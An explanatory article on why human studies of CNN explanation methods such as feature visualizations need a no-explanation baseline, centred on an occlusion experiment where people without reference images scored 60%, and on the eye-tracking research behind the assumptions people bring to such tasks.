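# Human performance without explanations as a baseline for testing explanation methods

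## Explanation tests, forced choice and chance level

A no-explanation baseline is the accuracy with which people predict an AI model's behavior without having seen any explanation of it. Researchers use it to judge explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information meant to help people understand why a model behaves as it does. Suppose people who have seen an explanation predict a model correctly on 80% of trials. They may have learned something about the model from the explanation, or they may have known enough beforehand to do nearly as well without it. Comparing their score with the 50% expected from a coin toss can't show which is true, but comparing it with the score of people who did the same task without the explanation gives much better evidence.

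### Explanation methods, units and activations

Many explanation methods deal with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), models that classify photographs. A CNN passes an image through a series of layers, each with many channels. A channel compares one small pattern with every position in its input and produces a grid of numbers, which are high wherever the pattern matches. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, call the channel a unit and average its grid into a single number, the unit's activation, which measures how strongly the unit responds to the image. One unit may have a high activation for photographs with stripes in them, another for photographs of dogs' faces. A computer can calculate every activation exactly, so an experimenter can mark people's predictions against the correct answer.

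A heatmap, or saliency map, explains a single decision by colouring each part of an image according to how much it mattered to the model's output. If a model classifies a photograph as a dog, the strongest colour might cover the ears and muzzle.

A feature visualization is a synthetic image optimised to activate one unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) make one in *Feature Visualization* by starting from random noise, calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, adjusting the pixels to increase it, and repeating the last two steps. Without further constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit but looks meaningless to people. Researchers therefore steer the process towards more natural-looking images, for instance by slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that still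 activate the unit after such changes build up.

Strongly activating natural images are simpler to obtain. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and shows people the photographs that activated it most.

The argument for synthetic images is that they should separate what causes a high activation from what often appears with it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear together with dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs don't show which of the two a unit responds to. The argument for photographs is that they vary naturally, while a single synthetic image can mislead. In one example from Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, a visualization seemed to show the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of visualizations suggested fur texture instead, and photographs confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled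 dog fur. These arguments concern what an explanation ought to convey, and experiments are needed to test whether people actually learn it.

### Why people are asked to predict the model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers largely judged explanations by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They did not think this unreasonable, since explanations are for people, but it gives no way to compare methods.

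People's ratings of explanations cannot replace measuring how well people can predict a model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had participants rate explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed the reasons behind a model's output, and then had the same participants predict the model's output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 corresponded to a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so a modest link is still possible.

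Prediction offers a firmer test. A person who understands why a model produces its outputs should be able to say what it will output next. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and researchers call the corresponding tests simulation tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions:

- In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The target is whatever the model really outputs, even if that output is wrong.
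- In counterfactual simulation, a person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different, specified output.

Later researchers changed both tasks. Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation gives away the answer, as some do. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum of features, comes with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. For the counterfactual task, they made the edits themselves, because open-ended suggestions are slow to collect, and asked people to predict the model's output on the altered input. One film review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model had classified it as positive. The altered version began "Mostly just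 bothers", and participants had to say whether the model would still classify it as positive, which it did. Most researchers now use "counterfactual simulation" to mean this version of the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare two kinds of explanation for language models, one of which is the reasons that the models themselves write out.

Understanding a model should lead to correct predictions, but correct predictions don't prove that an explanation helped people understand the model. People have their own ideas about which part of a photograph matters or whether a review is favourable, and those ideas may happen to match the model's behaviour.

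### The two-image task

Experimenters often put simulation tasks in the form of a forced choice: on every trial the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers, usually two. The two-alternative forced-choice task comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how well people detect and tell apart physical stimuli. A typical trial shows a very dim light at either the top or the bottom of a display, and the observer has to name the place. "I saw nothing" is not an allowed answer. People who would honestly report seeing nothing can still pick the right place more often than not, so the method registers information that they do not know they have. (In the list of possible experiments by Doshi-Velez and Kim, "binary forced choice" means something else, namely choosing the better of two explanations.)

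Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, applied this format to individual units of Inception V1, a CNN trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each trial tested one unit and showed two query images in the middle of the screen. One was among the 20 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit least, and the other ranked close to the top. Reference images at the sides showed what the unit responds to: nine activated it very strongly and nine very weakly. Participants had to choose the query image that also activated the unit strongly, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 3. They had unlimited time and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

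In the first experiment, ten people familiar with CNNs judged 45 units. They chose correctly on 82 ± 4% of trials (± two standard errors) when the reference images were feature visualizations. Accuracy rose to 92 ± 2% when the reference images were photographs, which the experimenters had included as a modest comparison for the synthetic images to beat. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on trials they answered correctly. The paper's summary compares the 82% with a chance level of 50% and concludes that feature visualizations provide helpful information. Unlike the comparison with photographs, that conclusion depends on what the 50% represents.

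### Where the 50% comes from

Theoretical chance is the expected accuracy of answers that are unrelated to the correct one. With two options in random positions it is 50%, and this holds for any habit a participant may have about sides. Let the correct option appear on the left with probability ½, drawn afresh on each trial, and let a participant choose the left side with probability *q*. The participant is right either by choosing left when the correct option is on the left or by choosing right when it is on the right:

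*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½

The *q* drops out. Someone who always presses left expects to score 50%, as does someone who alternates or tosses a coin.

Randomising the side of the correct option with equal probability keeps a guessing participant's expected accuracy at ½, even if they favour one side. If the correct option were on the left with probability *r* instead, a participant who guessed left with probability *q* would have an expected accuracy of ½ + 2(*q* − ½)(*r* − ½). With the correct option on the left in 60% of trials, a participant who always chose left would score 60% without knowing any of the answers. A fixed pattern of sides would be no safer if participants received feedback, because they could learn the pattern.

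Side preferences are common enough for this to matter. Psychologists call them position bias, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes as the typical response bias of forced-choice methods. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* (Treviño, Medina-Coss y León and Haro, 2020) found stable side preferences in both species, which weakened as the stimuli became easier to tell apart. In mice, raising the contrast of the target pattern from zero to full reduced the preferences by about 74%. Treviño and colleagues point out that sticking to one side is as good a strategy as any other when the stimuli carry no usable information.

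When the stimuli carry information, a side preference lowers accuracy. A participant who could answer 90% of trials correctly but presses left without looking on one trial in four has an expected score of ¼ × 50% + ¾ × 90%, or 80%. Position bias can therefore hide part of what someone has learned from an explanation, but it cannot by itself produce an expected score above 50%. To guard against it, Zimmermann and colleagues randomised the position of the correct image, made participants return the mouse to the centre after each trial, and excluded anyone who had answered only "left" or only "right".

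Someone who guesses can score above or below the expected 50% by luck. For one person guessing on 45 trials, the standard deviation is about 7.5 percentage points, so a score of 57% would be unremarkable. For the average of ten such people, it is about 2.4 points. By that measure, the 82% result of Borowski and colleagues is more than thirteen standard deviations above chance, so luck cannot explain it.

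### Testing the assumption behind theoretical chance

A score too high to be luck does not show that participants learned what they knew from the reference images. The theoretical chance level applies only if, without an explanation, people's answers have no statistical relation to the correct ones. Randomising positions removes the effect of habits about position, but not of preferences for what an option shows. A participant who prefers the photograph with the clearer object will choose it on either side. If the preferred image is correct more often than not, the participant will score above 50% with no knowledge of the unit. Forced choice is sensitive enough to detect even faint information, so faint assumptions will also affect the score.

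A no-explanation condition tests the assumption directly. Participants see the same kind of trial and answer the same question, but without the explanation. Their accuracy is the no-explanation baseline. A baseline near 50% means that, on average, people's assumptions about the options did not help them. A higher baseline means that people could have achieved part of the score in the explanation condition without the explanation, and a baseline below 50% would mean that their assumptions misled them.

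In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues also had the same ten people judge query images with no reference images beside them, and the participants scored close to chance. So 50% was a fair baseline for that experiment, and the reference images can explain most of the above-chance performance in the 82% result. The check was useful because the experimenters could not always tell how participants had reached their answers. They wrote, "we are often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

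Their second experiment had 23 participants, about half of them new to the field, and no condition without reference images. Accuracy with the full set of synthetic reference images was lower than in the first experiment, at 72 ± 4%, and accuracy with a single synthetic image was about 65%. The choice of baseline matters more at these lower scores. A score of 65% is clearly above 50%, but the effect would be only a third as large if people could reach 60% without reference images. The near-chance result from the first experiment makes a 60% baseline unlikely for this task, but that result does not carry over to tasks with other kinds of query images. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the two different photographs with two copies of one photograph, each with a patch covering a different place, people who saw no reference images chose correctly on 60 ± 3% of trials.

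## The occlusion experiment in which people without explanations scored 60%

The 60% comes from an experiment, published by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2021, that tested whether feature visualizations show people what causes a unit to respond. They reasoned that anyone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of hiding it. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, covering the head in a photograph should lower the activation substantially, while covering the grass should hardly change it. The idea came from reviewers' and audiences' comments on an earlier study by Borowski and colleagues. Both studies used the Inception V1 network.

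### One trial from start to finish

Each trial started with a photograph that strongly activated one unit in the network. To find these photographs, the experimenters ran about 600,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and selected the 20 with the highest activations for each unit. They scaled and cropped each selected photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, made two copies, and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each copy with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square hid about 16% of the photograph.

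A computer chose the two positions by comparing the unit's activation for every possible position of the square. One copy had the square where the activation was lowest, so the square hid as much as possible of what the unit was responding to. The other copy was the correct answer, because it had the square where the activation was highest and so hid the least of what the unit was responding to. The two squares could overlap.

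Participants saw the original photograph on the right of the screen, with the two copies below it. They also saw nine strongly activating reference images on the left, except in the no-explanation condition, which had none. The instructions described a machine that "favored" some images and asked which of the two copies it favored more, but did not mention units or activations. Participants also rated their confidence, as in the earlier study.

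For the instructions, the experimenters built an easy example by hand. The photograph showed a bird, a dog and some water, and the synthetic reference images for the unit contained fairly clear bird-like shapes. One copy of the photograph had a square over the bird and the other had a square over the dog, so the correct choice was the copy in which the bird was still visible. Without the reference images, nobody could know whether the bird or the dog mattered. If every trial had offered a choice between two equally prominent objects like this, people without reference images should have scored about 50%.

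Zimmermann and colleagues checked for two possible problems with the images. First, the grey or brown square might have made a photograph so unnatural that the network no longer processed it normally. The network's five most likely labels for the covered and uncovered versions overlapped for 97.8% of images, though this is a loose criterion if one shared label was enough. Second, the reference photographs might have shown the same kind of thing as the query photograph, in which case participants would have been classifying objects instead of predicting a unit's response. The ImageNet labels of the reference and query photographs seldom matched.

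### Five conditions, 18 units and 250 crowdworkers

The experiment had five conditions, which differed in the reference images:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations of the unit.
- **Natural:** nine photographs that activated the unit very strongly.
- **Mixed:** five such photographs and four feature visualizations, since researchers often look at both together.
- **Blurred:** strongly activating photographs with everything blurred except one square. The experimenters placed the sharp square where it kept the unit's activation highest, so these images pointed participants to the part that mattered.
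- **None:** no reference images. This was the no-explanation condition.

Inception V1 has nine consecutive modules, each split into several parallel branches. The experimenters randomly selected one unit from the 3 × 3 filter branch and one from the pooling branch of each module, for a total of 18. All 18 had been among the 45 units in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each took part in only one condition and answered 18 main trials, one per unit, without learning whether they were right. Five people in each condition worked on each of ten sets of query images, so each condition had 50 participants, who gave 900 answers about 180 pairs of copies. Of the 323 people who took part, Zimmermann and colleagues used only the 250 who passed a series of checks, and replaced the others.

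The paper's two first authors also took the test as experts, answering all 180 pairs in all five conditions. Their results give an idea of how well people can do when they fully understand the task and are certain to try.

### Accuracy with and without reference images

The paper by Zimmermann and colleagues gives these averages, where ± stands for two standard errors, or roughly a 95% interval:

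| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

Zimmermann and colleagues report the crowdworkers' accuracy with synthetic images as 68 ± 4% in their abstract, but as 67 ± 4% in the body of the paper and on their project page. The difference does not affect any of the conclusions.

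Crowdworkers without reference images did significantly worse than each of the four groups with them, which did not differ significantly from one another. The result for blurred images is perhaps the most surprising, because these images came close to showing participants where to look. Crowdworkers spent longer on them than on any other kind but scored no higher.

Luck cannot explain the 60%, which is about six standard deviations above chance for the average of 50 people guessing on 18 trials each. The participants also could not have learned about the 18 units from feedback, because they received none on the main trials. They must have used something they could see in the query images and their own ideas about what was likely to matter.

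The query images do carry some information about the unit, because each came from a photograph that activated it strongly. The uncovered photograph was a little like a single natural reference image, and a participant who saw a bright, distinctive pattern in it could suspect that the unit responded to that pattern. The 60% therefore measures what people can do with their assumptions and one strongly activating photograph.

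### What changes when the comparison is 60%

People who saw the synthetic images scored 17 or 18 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but only 7 or 8 points above the 60% scored by people who saw no reference images. People without the images therefore achieved more than half of the same improvement over guessing. On a test of 18 trials, a person who guesses expects 9 correct answers. The group without reference images averaged just under 11 and the group with synthetic images about 12, so nine feature visualizations per unit added between one and one and a half correct answers over the whole session.

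The baseline therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than "feature visualizations let people predict what an occlusion will do." Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that the synthetic images give people some helpful information about the most important part of an image, but not much more than they have with no visualization. The comparison with photographs does not depend on the baseline, because the same 60% applies to both. In that comparison, the synthetic images did no better than ordinary photographs.

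Careless crowdworkers are unlikely to be the reason the gain was small. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers across conditions. Crowdworkers also took longer when there were reference images to study, and their answers agreed with one another more often than they would by chance.

A second experiment also indicates that crowdworkers can make good use of reference images when the task allows it. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier two-photograph task on Mechanical Turk, with 130 people in each of two conditions and units from the 3 × 3 branch only. Participants chose correctly on 84 ± 3% of trials with natural reference images and on 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones.

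Accuracies from different tasks are hard to compare without their baselines. With synthetic images, crowdworkers scored 65% when choosing between two photographs and 67% when choosing between two occlusions. People without reference images scored close to 50% in the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues and 60% in the occlusion task, so the gain was about 15 points in the first task and about 7 in the second. This comparison is rough because the near-chance baseline came from ten people in a laboratory, and the online repetition had no condition without reference images.

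Accuracy with reference photographs fell from 84% to 67% in the occlusion task, a much larger drop than with synthetic images. A likely reason is that participants can often choose between two different photographs by matching the general subject. If the reference photographs all show dogs, they pick the photograph of a dog. This shortcut, which should have favoured reference photographs over synthetic images, does not work in the occlusion task because both options are copies of the same photograph. Without it, participants did as well with synthetic images as with reference photographs, but no better.

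### Large differences between units

The average of 60% covers units that differed greatly in difficulty. Accuracy was close to chance or somewhat above it for most of the 18 units, and very high for a few. One of the easiest units, in the pooling branch of the eighth module, seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a combination that was easy to see in both the reference and query images.

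Participants scored clearly below 50% on only one unit, in the pooling branch of the second module. Zimmermann and colleagues could not tell what this unit responded to from either the reference or the query images. Participants tended to choose the wrong copy, which suggests that they shared an idea of what was important and that the unit mostly responded to something else. An average above 50% can therefore hide units for which people's assumptions are misleading.

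For most units, the five conditions gave fairly similar results. A unit that was easy with reference images tended to be easy without them, and accuracy often depended more on the unit than on whether people had an explanation. But the results for single units are noisy. Each is based on 50 answers per condition, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, and those answers cover only ten photographs. Accuracy also varied considerably between photographs for the same unit, and only five people in each condition judged any one pair of copies.

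Some of the variation had to do with how much the position of the square mattered to the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues measured this with the relative activation difference:

(activation of the correct copy − activation of the wrong copy) ÷ activation of the uncovered photograph

If a photograph has an activation of 10 and its copies have activations of 9 and 3, the relative difference is 0.6, and the wrong copy has lost most of what the unit responds to. If the copies have activations of 9 and 8, the relative difference is only 0.1. That could happen with a texture that fills the whole photograph, because no single square can hide much of it. The relative differences varied widely even though the experimenters had chosen the best and worst positions of the square for every photograph.

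Participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. The rank correlation, which is 0 if two orderings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, was between 0.43 and 0.60 for the pooling branch, depending on the condition, and weaker for the 3 × 3 branch. In the pooling branch, it was 0.43 even for participants who saw no reference images. They did not know what the unit responded to, but they were more often right when it responded to something that one square could hide. Such things are probably often compact and conspicuous, so a person would pick them out too.

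### How the group without reference images differed in other ways

The groups differed in more than whether they saw reference images. The experimenters had to adapt several parts of the procedure for the group that saw none, and most of these changes could have made the reference images look more useful than they were.

People with reference images did practice trials in blocks of four, with feedback, and had to repeat them until they got a whole block right. Anyone who needed more than five attempts was excluded. The group without reference images did not have to meet this standard, because the practice trials had no obvious right answer without the images. The other four groups were therefore better practised on average, and they included only people who had shown they could use reference images. Either difference could have widened the gap between 60% and 67%.

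The catch trials also differed between groups. These were three very easy trials, mixed in with the rest to check whether participants were paying attention, and participants had to get at least two right. For the groups with reference images, the trials used units that were especially easy to understand. For the group without them, the experimenters replaced the wrong copy with a partly covered image belonging to a different unit, which made the answer obvious. Passing the check required attention in every group, but in the groups with reference images it also required some skill at the task.

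Pay and time also differed. Crowdworkers without reference images received $0.70 and took about 210 seconds on average, while the others received $1.95 and took about 397 seconds. This came to about $12 an hour for the first group and almost $18 for the rest, although the researchers had aimed for $15 for both. The minimum times were lower without reference images, at 15 seconds instead of 20 for reading the instructions and 40 instead of 90 for the whole session. People who rushed were therefore more likely to remain in the no-explanation group, and their guesses would pull its average towards 50%. But a shorter session is less tiring, which could have helped this group a little.

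The sizes of these effects are unknown. If they did matter, the true no-explanation baseline was probably somewhat above 60% and the reference images added less than 7 points. That would strengthen the paper's main conclusion that feature visualizations help little, but weaken the claim that they help at all.

The same two experts answered in every condition, so differences in pay or selection could not affect the comparison between their scores. They scored 62% without reference images and between 68% and 73% with them, a gap of at least 6 points. This is only a partial check, but it makes it unlikely that the gap among crowdworkers comes entirely from differences between their groups.

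However, the experts' 62% is not a clean baseline either. Before answering any trials, they had marked which copy of each query image hid more of the main object, because the researchers wanted to know how well a simple rule about objects would perform. Having just judged every photograph by its main object, they may have been more likely to answer on that basis in the no-explanation condition, which came first. They then did the synthetic and natural conditions, in opposite orders, followed by the mixed and the blurred condition. By the later conditions they knew the photographs well, which may explain some of their improvement. One advantage of this order was that they had not yet seen the reference images for these trials when they set their baseline.

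### One network and one size of square

Zimmermann and colleagues used strongly activating photographs and the most extreme positions for the square to give participants the best possible chance. But the task still limited how well anyone could do. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what the unit responds to, or cover other things along with it, and even the experts were right on only about 70% of trials with reference images. A more precise way of hiding parts of an image might reveal knowledge that the squares did not.

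The reference images could also have been more informative, because the occlusion experiment showed only strongly activating ones. Borowski and colleagues had found that people did better when they saw weakly activating images next to the strongly activating ones, and three of their participants had stressed how much the weak ones helped. A set with both kinds might have added more than 7 points to the baseline.

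The 60% comes from 18 units in a single network, Inception V1, which was already an old design in 2021. Researchers have since tested people on other networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models using the two-photograph task. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used the occlusion task to test a newer kind of feature visualization, again with a control group that saw none. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the baseline can change with the network. People given almost uninformative reference images in the two-photograph task scored 60.0% for one network but only 53.6% for another.

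## What people take to be the important part of an image

To find out which assumptions could have produced the 60% accuracy without reference images, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote down four simple rules a person could follow. They worked out how often each rule would have given the correct answer for the same 180 pairs of copies.

### Four rules for choosing without an explanation

Participants could not know which square hid less of what the unit responded to. Each rule instead uses something a person can see or a computer can calculate from the photograph.

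The centre rule is to choose the copy whose square lies further from the middle. Important objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the middle, so a person who assumes that units respond to objects could do fairly well by keeping the middle visible. A computer can apply this rule using only the positions of the squares.

The object rule is to choose the copy that leaves more of the main object visible. It reflects object bias, the tendency to assume that the main object in an image is what matters to the model. It does this more directly than the centre rule, because main objects are sometimes off to one side. The rule requires human judgement, so for every pair, three of the researchers marked the copy whose square hid more of the most prominent object, and the other copy counted as the rule's answer. They flagged pairs in which they could not make out a main object, and the analysis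 treated the rule's answers for those pairs as 50/50 guesses.

The variance rule is to choose the copy whose square hides the plainer patch. A computer measures plainness by the standard deviation of the pixels under each square, which is close to zero for a clear blue sky and high for stripes or leaves. Someone who follows this rule assumes that covering a plain area is unlikely to affect the unit much.

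The saliency rule is to choose the copy whose square hides the part that people are less likely to look at. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated this with DeepGaze IIE rather than by tracking anyone's eyes. DeepGaze IIE is a neural network that predicts where people's eyes come to rest in a photograph by averaging the predictions of several internal models. It gives each pixel a probability, and the sum of the probabilities under a square is the expected share of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) that fall there. If the shares are 30% for one square and 8% for the other, the rule is to choose the copy with the 8% square. DeepGaze IIE predicts real eye movements well, at least when people look at pictures without a particular task. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, tested it on five eye-tracking datasets, and on one common measure it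 did nearly as well as a prediction made from other people's fixations on the same photograph.

The four rules often lead to the same choice. If a photograph shows a bird in the middle of a clear sky, and one copy has a square over the bird while the other has a square over a corner of the sky, all four favour the copy with the covered corner. The rules can disagree on more complicated photographs, such as one with a plain black dog at the edge and a brightly patterned carpet in the middle. The centre and variance rules then favour keeping the carpet visible, while the object rule and probably the saliency rule favour keeping the dog visible.

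### How often the rules gave the right answer

The object rule was right on 63 ± 1% of trials and the variance rule on 63%. The centre and saliency rules did less well. The ± 1% reflects only the coin tosses in the flagged pairs. The choice of photographs adds more uncertainty, since a 63% score on 180 pairs has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The object and variance scores are therefore well above 50%, but not clearly different from the 60% that people scored without reference images.

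Someone who simply protected the main object, without seeing any reference images, would have scored only about 4 points less than the crowdworkers who studied nine reference images for each unit. Zimmermann and colleagues took this as further evidence that the reference images add little. The variance rule, a calculation on pixels that doesn't involve recognizing objects, was as accurate as three people's judgements about objects.

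Those judgements were often uncertain. In 36 of the 180 pairs, at least two of the three judges gave the lowest confidence rating, and in another 22 pairs one judge did so while the other two gave opposite answers. These 58 pairs, almost a third of the total, had no clear main object. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that many ImageNet photographs contain more than one prominent object, so the object rule may not have a correct answer for every pair.

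The 63% is the average of the three judges' individual scores, and the researchers averaged the crowdworkers' scores in the same way. When the researchers had the three judges vote on each pair instead, the accuracy of the object rule rose to 70 ± 2%. A rise of this size is unsurprising, because a vote removes some individual errors. Three people who were each right on 63% of trials would reach 69% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Comparing the 70% with a single crowdworker's score would therefore be unfair.

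If the vote was right on about half of the 58 unclear pairs, it must have been right on about 97 of the other 122, or 80%. So when a photograph had a clear main object, protecting that object was usually the right choice, even though nobody had selected the photographs for their objects.

### Matching accuracy and matching answers

People scored 60% and two of the rules scored 63%, but these similar scores don't mean that people were following either rule, because a person and a rule can be right equally often on different trials. Suppose a participant is right on trials 1 to 6 of a ten-trial test, and a rule is right on trials 5 to 10. Both score 60%, but the participant's choice matches the rule's only on trials 5 and 6.

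Different rules can also produce the same average score. A group could score 60% because some members protect objects while others protect colourful patches, or because each person does one or the other depending on the photograph. Some might also follow a better rule on some trials and guess on the rest. To identify the rule people use, researchers have to compare answers trial by trial.

Zimmermann and colleagues did this with Cohen's kappa, a measure of how often two sets of answers match beyond what chance would produce:

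κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two participants answer 20 trials and choose the same copy on 14 of them, so their observed agreement is 70%. If each chooses the left copy half the time, they would agree on 50% of trials by chance. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. Correcting for chance matters when participants favor one side. Two participants who each press "left" on 90% of trials would agree on 82% of trials by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% would give a kappa of 0.

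The researchers calculated kappa for every possible pair of participants, and for every participant paired with a rule, and averaged the results. All the averages were 0.40 or lower. People shared some assumptions, but even at a kappa of 0.40, a pair's answers differ on about three trials in ten.

Among the rules, participants agreed most with the saliency rule, even though the variance rule was more accurate, and least with the centre rule. Zimmermann and colleagues did not calculate agreement (kappa) with the object rule, which corresponds most directly to object bias, because about a third of the pairs had no clear answer. They could have restricted the comparison to the 122 clearer pairs, although that would have left only about 12 trials per participant.

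Participants agreed with the saliency rule more than they agreed with one another. Agreement between two people can be lower because it is reduced by both people's lapses and random choices, while agreement with a fixed rule is reduced by only one person's. If two people each match the rule's choice on 80% of trials, and depart from it independently, they agree with each other on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With chance agreement at 50%, each person's kappa with the rule would be 0.60, and their kappa with each other would be 0.36.

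People could agree closely with the saliency rule without deciding by noticing where their eyes went. Main objects attract the eye, so someone who always protected the main object would often agree with the saliency rule. The saliency rule may also contain part of the centre rule, because DeepGaze models usually combine image features with a general map of how often people look at each position. Separating the rules would require many pairs like the black dog and the patterned carpet, where the rules lead to different choices.

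### Why people look at the centre

Vision scientists have studied three of these assumptions for decades by tracking people's eye movements. The best-established finding is that people look at the middle of a picture more than at its edges, which is called the central fixation bias.

One cause of the bias towards the centre is that photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, recorded the eye movements of 17 people watching 40 video clips with abrupt scene changes. The bias was stronger when viewers judged the interesting parts of the clips to be closer to the centre.

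Tatler found in *The central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2007) that people tend to look at the centre of a photograph even when its content lies mostly to one side. *Behavioral biases when viewing multiplexed scenes* discusses an explanation from Parkhurst and colleagues, that people may have learned from experience to expect the important content at the centre, and so look there even when it is elsewhere.

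Part of the bias towards the centre has less to do with expectations about content. In *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016), Rothkegel and colleagues traced some of it to the sudden appearance of the picture, since the bias shrank when people had to wait before moving their eyes. People might also prefer to look at the middle of the screen, where most experimenters put their pictures. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University tested this in *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* (2025) by showing 20 students 360 photographs at many different positions on a large screen. Wherever the photograph appeared, the students still looked towards its centre.

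The bias is so strong that a map of the centre can predict fixations well with no information about the picture. Researchers trained versions of *DeepGaze III*, a relative of DeepGaze IIE, with and without access to the photographs. They scored each version in bits per fixation, which measure the improvement over treating all positions as equally likely. On the standard dataset MIT1003, the centre map scored 0.91 bits and the version with photographs scored 1.94, so the centre alone provided nearly half of the improvement. The two scores were closer still on another dataset, CAT2000. The researchers also calculated the probability that a model gives a higher value to a spot where someone looked than to a spot where nobody did, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.849 for the centre map and 0.880 for the version with photographs.

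Some well-known models of gaze predict fixations less well than a map that only favours the centre of the image. In *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, Hayes and Henderson examined three models that predict fixations from local differences in features such as colour, brightness and edges. These models also tend to favour the centre whatever the picture shows. In tasks where viewers favoured the centre too, the full models explained on average 23% less of the variation in fixations than their centre preferences did alone.

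Gaze researchers face much the same problem as researchers who test explanations, since a model can look successful merely because it captures people's general habit of looking at the centre of an image. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) recommends a similar remedy, measuring how much a model improves on a map of the centre. Kümmerer and colleagues found that the strength of the centre bias also varies between datasets, so a centre map from one dataset is a poor baseline for another.

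Participants in the occlusion experiment agreed least with the centre rule, even though the centre strongly attracts the eye. One reason may be timing, since the bias is strongest in the first fixations and people without reference images took almost four seconds per trial, which left time to look elsewhere. Another likely reason is that the rule always favours the square further from the middle, even when the difference is too small for anyone to notice. People may also look at the centre without thinking that it matters. *DeepGaze III* estimates that the content of the photographs could account for only about 31% of the centre bias in MIT1003, and that about 60% was purely a preference for the centre.

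### Objects, contrast and meaning

Objects attract the eye more strongly than the centre does. *Salient objects dominate the central fixation bias when orienting toward images* reports an experiment in which participants saw images with one conspicuous object on a structured background and were told to look at the centre, at the object, or at a point halfway between the two. Their first eye movements drifted towards the centre whatever the instructions, but they drifted more towards the object, and the object had the stronger effect when the two competed directly. If people's judgements also favour objects over the centre, that would fit their low agreement with the centre rule.

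Some evidence also supports the assumption behind the variance rule. Pham, Goetz and colleagues (2026) note in *The impact of visual features on fixations while viewing natural scenes* that brightness, contrast and the density of edges predict where people look, even after allowing for the centre bias. People rarely look at uniform areas such as sky or sand. However, these areas also tend to contain nothing meaningful, so this evidence alone cannot show whether contrast or meaning attracts the eye.

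Hayes and Henderson tried to measure meaning directly by cutting photographs into thousands of small circular patches and asking 369 people to rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. The raters saw each patch on its own, so they could not know whether it came from the centre of the photograph. The researchers then combined the ratings into a map for each photograph. With a centre preference added, these maps explained on average 10% more of the variation in fixations than the centre preference alone.

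This is good evidence that people tend to look at what other people find meaningful. It may also explain why untrained participants in the occlusion experiment would share assumptions they had not discussed. Low-level contrast may also influence where people look, but the comparison between the two kinds of map suggests that meaning matters more.

### Looking, judging and what a network uses

People can look at parts of an image that they don't think are important, and a neural network may use different parts from those people look at or think are important. The terminology tends to hide these differences. *BubbleView* (2017), for example, uses "importance maps" for maps of both eye fixations and mouse clicks. To find out what people think is important, researchers have to ask them to choose it deliberately.

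*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) used a two-player online game to study which parts of an image people consider important. One player saw a photograph of an object and dragged the mouse over the parts that seemed most useful for recognising it. The other started with a blank screen, saw only those parts as they were revealed, and had to type the object's name. The pair scored higher by revealing less, so the first player had a reason to start with the most useful part. For a pair of glasses, players revealed the frame more than the lenses.

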